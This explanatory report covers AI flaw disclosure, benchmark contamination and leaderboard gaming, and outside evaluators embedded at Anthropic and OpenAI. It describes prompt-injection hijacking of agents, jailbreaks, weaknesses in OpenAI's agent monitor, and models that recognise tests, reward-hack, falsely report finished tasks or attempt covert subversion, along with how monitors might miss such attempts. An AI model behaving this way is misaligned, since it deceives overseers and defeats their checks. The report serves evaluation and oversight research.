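Bounties connect one researcher to one company, which works poorly when several companies share a flaw. Coordinated flaw disclosure is an agreed procedure for reporting an AI flaw to everyone affected and publishing it after they have had time to fix it. It adapts a long-standing practice in software security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three measures to make this work: a standard report form with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a central way to pass reports to every affected developer.

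*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the researcher had accessed it, both of which developers need to find the problem. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model probably has the same flaw.

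In response, FLARE-AI introduces a free reporting tool of the same name. A researcher who finds that one hidden instruction hijacks three companies' agents currently has to find three forms, work out whether each company considers the flaw in scope, and describe it three times.

A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise they fill in at least six fields and name the affected models. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get it. The person can send it to all of them at once or just download it, and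 the tool keeps no copy by default.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, and several recipients of reports have committed to connecting their systems to it. They have a working demonstration, but no data yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also doesn't follow up the reports it delivers. In software security, a coordination centre such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon can contact companies and help them agree on a publication date. FLARE-AI can send a report to CERT, but CERT's staff still have to do that work for AI flaws.

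Developers also need to agree on which reports are urgent. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would probably rate very low, since Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

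A shared scale might have led to a calmer response in June, but this one could give a low rating to a weakness that many companies' models share. It compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, so each company could point to the others' models and conclude that fixing its own would make little difference. It would make more sense to rate the combined danger of a shared flaw and ask all the companies to act together.

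Publication is the hardest part to coordinate. If a flaw affects ten developers and each has an independent 90% chance of fixing it within 90 days, the chance that all ten will fix it in time is about 35%. Some flaws may have no complete fix, especially in open-weight models. Waiting for every developer would let the slowest one keep the flaw secret indefinitely. A coordinator could instead set a fixed date after which the researcher may describe the harm and name the affected models, while withholding the prompts that caused it.

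## Open benchmarks and public leaderboards

Competitions such as Gray Swan's show how models fail under attack, while benchmarks compare models on the same tasks. Anyone can download an open benchmark's tasks, answers and scoring software, test any released model, and rerun the test if they doubt the result. A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores.

### Building, running and scoring a benchmark

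FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the problems are private, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes in detail the procedure for creating them. Mathematicians write original problems and other experts check them. Each problem needs an answer that a computer can verify, such as a whole number, so nobody has to read a proof.

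Epoch's software gives the model one problem and a tool for running Python code, and the model submits a short program that returns its answer. The model can use up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but once it reaches 660,000 it must answer in its next message. It earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

These choices affect the score. A model that needed 1.2 million tokens for a problem would fail it but might succeed under a higher limit. Chance also affects scores, especially on small problem sets. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a score of 88% has a margin of error of about ten points.

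Most reasoning benchmarks use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete because models have become too good at such tasks. For example, CAISI found only a small gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond.

### How answers leak

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders reproduce results and find mistakes in the questions. But it also leads to contamination, where tasks and answers get into the text that developers use to train later models. Manheim adds in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often aim for better performance on well-known tests even when no answers have leaked.

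If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will get that fifth right, plus 60% of the rest, and score 68%. A better model that had memorised nothing could get the same score, so nobody could tell the two apart from the score alone.

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to contamination because it consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects whose fixes are on the public web. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it for nearly every major model. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage into training data. The company had checked its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination.

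Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with checks for leaked answers, any unstated requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. This would help readers judge how far to discount a score, though it wouldn't stop leaks.

### Private and refreshed test sets

Keeping the tasks private makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out. Anyone who tests a closed model through an API has to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

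Another option is to keep writing new tasks. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra might have seen old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version of ExploitBench with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes First Proof, which also uses problems that models have not seen before.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so no answers existed to leak. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The design is very resistant to contamination, but once a solution to a problem is published, its answer can leak.

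| | Public set | Private set | Refreshed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders repeat the test? | Yes | No | Only if the organisers release the tasks |
| Can outsiders find errors? | Yes | Only in published samples | Only if the organisers release the tasks |
| Risk of leaked answers | High, and rises with time | Lower, unless a developer has a copy | Low for the newest tasks |
| Comparison over time | Easy until answers leak | Easy | Hard, because new tasks may be harder or easier |

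### Who publishes the measurements

Epoch AI runs its own tests and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 when OpenAI released it in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. But the order depends on which tests are included. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led on software, by 167 to 164. Small leads also mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a confidence interval from 159.0 to 164.9. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index.

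The same two models lead the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and compares their prices. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59.

That ranking put the older GPT-6 Astra at about 57, although Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had given it 61 in September. Lambert's *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) discussed a new version of the company's benchmarks in late October, which would explain the drop. The model itself probably hadn't become worse. Readers can therefore compare models only within one version of an index.

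MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, also measures chatbot safety. Its AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots with prompts from twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime. Other AI models judge the replies, and each chatbot gets one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons publishes practice prompts but keeps the official test prompts hidden.

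Arena, which used to be called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, relies on the public. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the probability that a voter prefers it is:

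1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The votes are useful for showing which answers people like, but voters can't always tell whether an answer is correct.

### Inspect, a testing tool from a government

The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them and with which tools, and a scorer that marks the answers. The software logs each run, so another tester can see the settings and find out why a model failed. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made versions of many published benchmarks. METR and Epoch AI use Inspect.

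People who distrust government testing have little reason to object to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. Users choose their own tests and models and don't have to show the institute their results. If a later government stopped supporting Inspect, users could keep the code and develop it themselves. By contrast, when US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, nobody outside could carry on its work.

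Like other shared tools, Inspect can spread an error. If a popular scorer marks correct answers as wrong, everyone who uses it will get the same false result, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Inspect also doesn't give users any more access to closed models than they already had.

### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), a team that included several researchers from the AI company Cohere, investigated Arena's rankings in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed about two million head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The team found no private tests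 by academic labs.

To measure the effect, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers get more Arena data to train on. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

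Arena disputed much of this. It said any developer could test several versions under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also noted that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, not human voters. These points are fair, and the paper discloses that Cohere competes on the leaderboard it was criticising.

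They don't justify hiding the scores of discarded versions. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena acknowledged that Meta had customised its Llama 4 entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. He later criticised Arena's first reply to the paper for skipping over the problem of cherry-picking.

### The best of 27

Even without a customised version, choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. Imagine that a company privately tests 27 equally good versions of a model. Each measured score is the true score, μ, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The errors roughly cancel out in the average of the 27 scores, but the highest score is probably one with a large positive error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is:

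μ + 2.0σ

The company gains about two standard deviations by reporting the best of 27 scores, without improving anything. The 95% confidence intervals for Cohere's two identical copies extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 would therefore be about 21 points too high, which is more than the 17-point gap between the two copies.

Arena estimated from a simulation that the gain was about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 should exceed the true score by about 2.25 standard deviations of the random error, so Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for 27 versions. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of votes, because quadrupling the votes halves the random error.

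The larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation deserve less weight. The researchers report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In a technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation mixed random error with real differences between versions, and argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a developer find its best version. That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, but Meta's customised entry is a reason to doubt that it always is.

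Votes cast after a model's release reduce the bias. If Arena combined 3,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the inflation would remain, while counting only the new votes would eliminate it.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Judging by the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena had clearly adopted one of them and partly adopted another by April 2026.

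| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw a version |
| Limit the number of private versions, for instance to three at a time | Several allowed, with no published limit |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models most often where their ratings are least certain | Usually equal odds, with more exposure for new and leading models |
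| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. These rules deal with much of the random inflation and with substitutions like Meta's. But a company can still test many versions and keep the losing scores secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a result reflects selection.

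Arena has become more open about its mistakes. In May 2026 it reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that voters in one new format favoured the answer on the left, and that it now corrects for this. In October it replaced a score that measured how quickly agents recovered from errors, because agents that made no errors got no credit.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A company can also get an advantage by paying for a benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor for Epoch complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding.

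Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as the sponsor, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch conceded that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

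Epoch acknowledged in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the FrontierMath problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

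A later test was reassuring about OpenAI's conduct. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-back problems (25%) and three of the problems OpenAI had access to (11%). Training on the answers should have produced the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to prove much, and the result is not direct evidence about o3.

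Epoch promised not to give OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, and to tell future contributors who was paying and who would see their work. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. These changes make the conflict of interest visible, but OpenAI still has access that its competitors don't.

Secrecy also gave outsiders little chance of noticing errors in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, because Epoch AI had published only a few of the problems. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If all of those errors had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58%.

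Scores rose on the corrected version, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had therefore distorted estimates of what models could do much more than they distorted comparisons between models.

### One benchmark, many test setups

A comparison is only fair if the models take the same test under the same conditions. When companies run benchmarks themselves, they often change the conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post from May 2026 by the person who wrote OpenAI's explanation for dropping SWE-bench Verified, documents how the companies ran that benchmark:

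- Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.
- For Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic turned reasoning on and averaged 25 attempts, after averaging five for Opus 4.5. It went back to five for Opus 4.7.
- OpenAI used only 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards.
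- Google apparently used the whole set for Gemini 3 and averaged ten attempts.

Leaving out tasks can change a score noticeably, whereas averaging more attempts mainly makes it more precise. A model that solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 83.9%. On all 500, it would score between 80% and 84.6%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. That difference is enough to change the ranking when companies' scores are a point or two apart.

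The post proposes that outside bodies run every benchmark that companies report when they launch a model. A company would give the tester a near-final version at least a week before release. The tester would run it in a standard setup, and also in the company's own setup if the company wished, and would publish both scores. Until such bodies exist, companies could agree on common settings and retest their current and older models. The post compares this with Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme that crash-tests cars. Carmakers attacked its tests at first but came to value good ratings because the ratings help sell cars.

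The proposal is sensible, but the post concedes that companies have little incentive to join as long as unclear scores give them all good publicity. It suggests that governments and large businesses could require outside testing before signing contracts, which would give the testers some of the authority they lack.

Marie (2026) complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies were still publishing scores in September with very little information about how they had produced them. Going by those scores alone, he wrote, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 seemed to be the best model for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests that month and ranked Fable 5.1 first with 70 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 67, about level with Muse Spark 1.3.

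### What a leaderboard can settle

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The evidence supports him when benchmarks are used to compare released models. Keeping test answers private, collecting fresh votes and testing models under common settings each address a specific fault, and outside bodies can introduce most of these measures without government help.

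Benchmarks are a less reliable guide to what a model can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Safety is even harder to infer from a score. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses records of real sessions to measure how often agents take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task. Real sessions are a promising source of evidence, partly because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better in it. But they provide little information about rare failures. If an agent did nothing seriously harmful in 10,000 independent sessions, its true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent running a million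 sessions a day would cause about 300 serious incidents daily.

Leaderboards also cover only the models that developers submit or release. Meta's 27 private versions were on Arena's site, but outsiders had no official way to identify them and could not see their scores. Leaderboards cannot cover the internal models and company practices that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review.

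## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work on their premises and use some of their internal systems. These embedded evaluators depend on the company for nearly everything they see, but they see far more than anyone who tests a model from outside.

### What a test just before release misses

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model in the few weeks before its release. By then the developer's own staff may have used it for some time, with fewer restrictions than customers face. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside a company could do serious damage before any outsider tests it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

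The danger looked much less theoretical after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the details shook the AI field and that worries about catastrophic risk caught the public's attention.

Safety also depends on a developer's procedures, which nobody can judge by testing a model through an API. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in place up to 21 July, according to a summary published with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

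A model that recognises tests can also make the results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests. If they run 100 tests, they have an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 13% if the model couldn't recognise tests. If they run 1,000, they will probably see an example, but will still underestimate the true rate by a factor of ten.

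Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that external testing needs embedded evaluators to be meaningful. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight, and that they can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for good results, so one that learns to please the grader may look better on tests while becoming less trustworthy.

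Evaluators who have only the finished model can't easily find out when such a habit began or what caused it. With checkpoints, they can compare the model at different stages of training, and with training records, they can look for tasks that rewarded the habit. Transcripts of the model's work inside the company also help, because the model had fewer signs there that it was being tested. These sources give evaluators more evidence than test results alone, though test recognition can still cause problems because a model might treat all its work as monitored.

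### From a pledge to contracts

METR reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims before it had anyone working inside the company. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR could challenge what it received, but it had little chance of finding something that Anthropic hadn't thought to mention.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down AI development.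 He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for assessors, which would give developers time to fix problems before findings are published and let them request redactions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists the work OpenAI wanted, including tests of whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and whether its agents stay within access controls. Both companies also promised to use outside evaluators when they signed the White House accord.

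Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

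Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls pilot assessors. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text.

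### What the evaluators agreed to

The arrangements differ a good deal in scope. A dash in the table marks a term that is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | — | Six | — | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Ongoing | Two assessments planned | Four months | Six weeks from early December | — |
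| Access | Internal tools and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts, safety documents | Model internals |
| Payment | None, but free model usage | None | — | None, but OpenAI pays for computing | — |
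| Who approves staff | — | — | — | OpenAI | — |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI can remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI may ask for a delay | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | No results about internal-only models | OpenAI may ask for a delay |

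In a pilot with OpenAI, Transluce's staff will review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its staff can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

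The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because embedding is supposed to help with the models that outsiders can't test. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model, but the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has released. The complete findings will go to a senior body, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this is still oversight within OpenAI's own structure.

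Apollo's main difficulty may be the limits on publishing what staff tell it. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team often ignores a certain alarm, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence, such as the alarm's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason to want gossip checked before publication, but the rule works poorly when staff know about a problem that the records don't show.

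The engineer might also be unable to speak privately. NPR reports that Apollo's researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators are missing.

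OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he considers the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. The terms support him, because an evaluator who can see only selected records, and whom staff need permission to talk to, has less access than an ordinary employee. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of them. This work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is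 not an independent check of the company's claims.

METR's planned work is closer to an independent check. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chooses the run and sets METR's access, but METR decides what to look for within those limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

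Apollo and Transluce have not reported yet. Apollo's four-month project will end around March 2027, and it plans one report on what training rewards and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect a scheming model. Transluce should finish its six-week pilot with OpenAI in mid-January, and the two intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's work on the training run was only an intention when OpenAI announced it.

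### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic is the best available example of what embedded evaluators can produce. METR wanted to know whether AI was helping Anthropic develop better AI more quickly. If AI sped up development enough, new models could arrive faster than anyone could test them.

Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced its employee-like access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore an imperfect guide to what the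 six METR employees can do now.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear goals and answers.

The interval supports the view that progress sped up, but it comes from only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

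METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic is working at 2.0 times its earlier rate, and the contributions simply add together, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the company would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI.

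METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings matter because they concern work the public can't observe and come from an outside group that talked to the people doing it.

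### What readers can check

Anthropic's redactions let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The removed evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

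Readers can check whether METR's published reasoning makes sense, how much its estimate depends on the method, and whether its conclusion goes further than the published evidence allows. They can also roughly compare the estimate with Epoch AI's public index, which includes released Claude models. If Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, its future releases should show it, unless the benchmarks become too easy to measure the difference. METR warned that the benchmarks were already starting to become too easy.

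Readers can't check the 80% figure in the same way, because METR didn't publish separate estimates for each stage of model training and readers can't see the evidence that most influenced its guess. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might therefore reach a different answer from the same evidence, but the redactions, which also hide trade secrets, prevent outside experts from trying.

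Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, halfway through the project and before METR had reached a conclusion. Such a check would be especially useful if a company promised to slow its capabilities research, since computing records could show whether it had. METR disclosed the cancellation, so readers at least know what it didn't verify. But METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, which gives any evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

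The assessment still changed what the public knew about Anthropic's claims. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

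A reader of the public report could easily have thought that Anthropic was well short of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Making that comparison required reading both versions.

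### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. An evaluator can spend months in a company's offices, read thousands of documents and still lack the evidence to support an important claim about safety.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR, which had access to non-public material, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the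 risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as METR's own tests.

Evidence needs a claim that it could contradict. OpenAI's principles define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims. Apollo will examine four of them at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
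- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough that Apollo could find one to be false, but they are hard to confirm. Suppose models had a million internal sessions and attempted subversion in 50 of them. An evaluator who read 1,000 sessions at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the attempts. To have a 95% chance, she would need to read nearly 60,000. Nobody will read that many by hand, so evaluators will have to rely on automated searches. If they use the company's own monitor to choose which sessions to read, they will miss the same attempts the monitor misses.

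Apollo can partly get around this by testing the monitor separately, for instance by planting examples of subversion and counting how many it catches. If it caught 90% of a varied set of planted examples, finding no subversion in the real sessions would be fairly reassuring. But a model might attempt a kind of subversion that the evaluators hadn't thought to plant.

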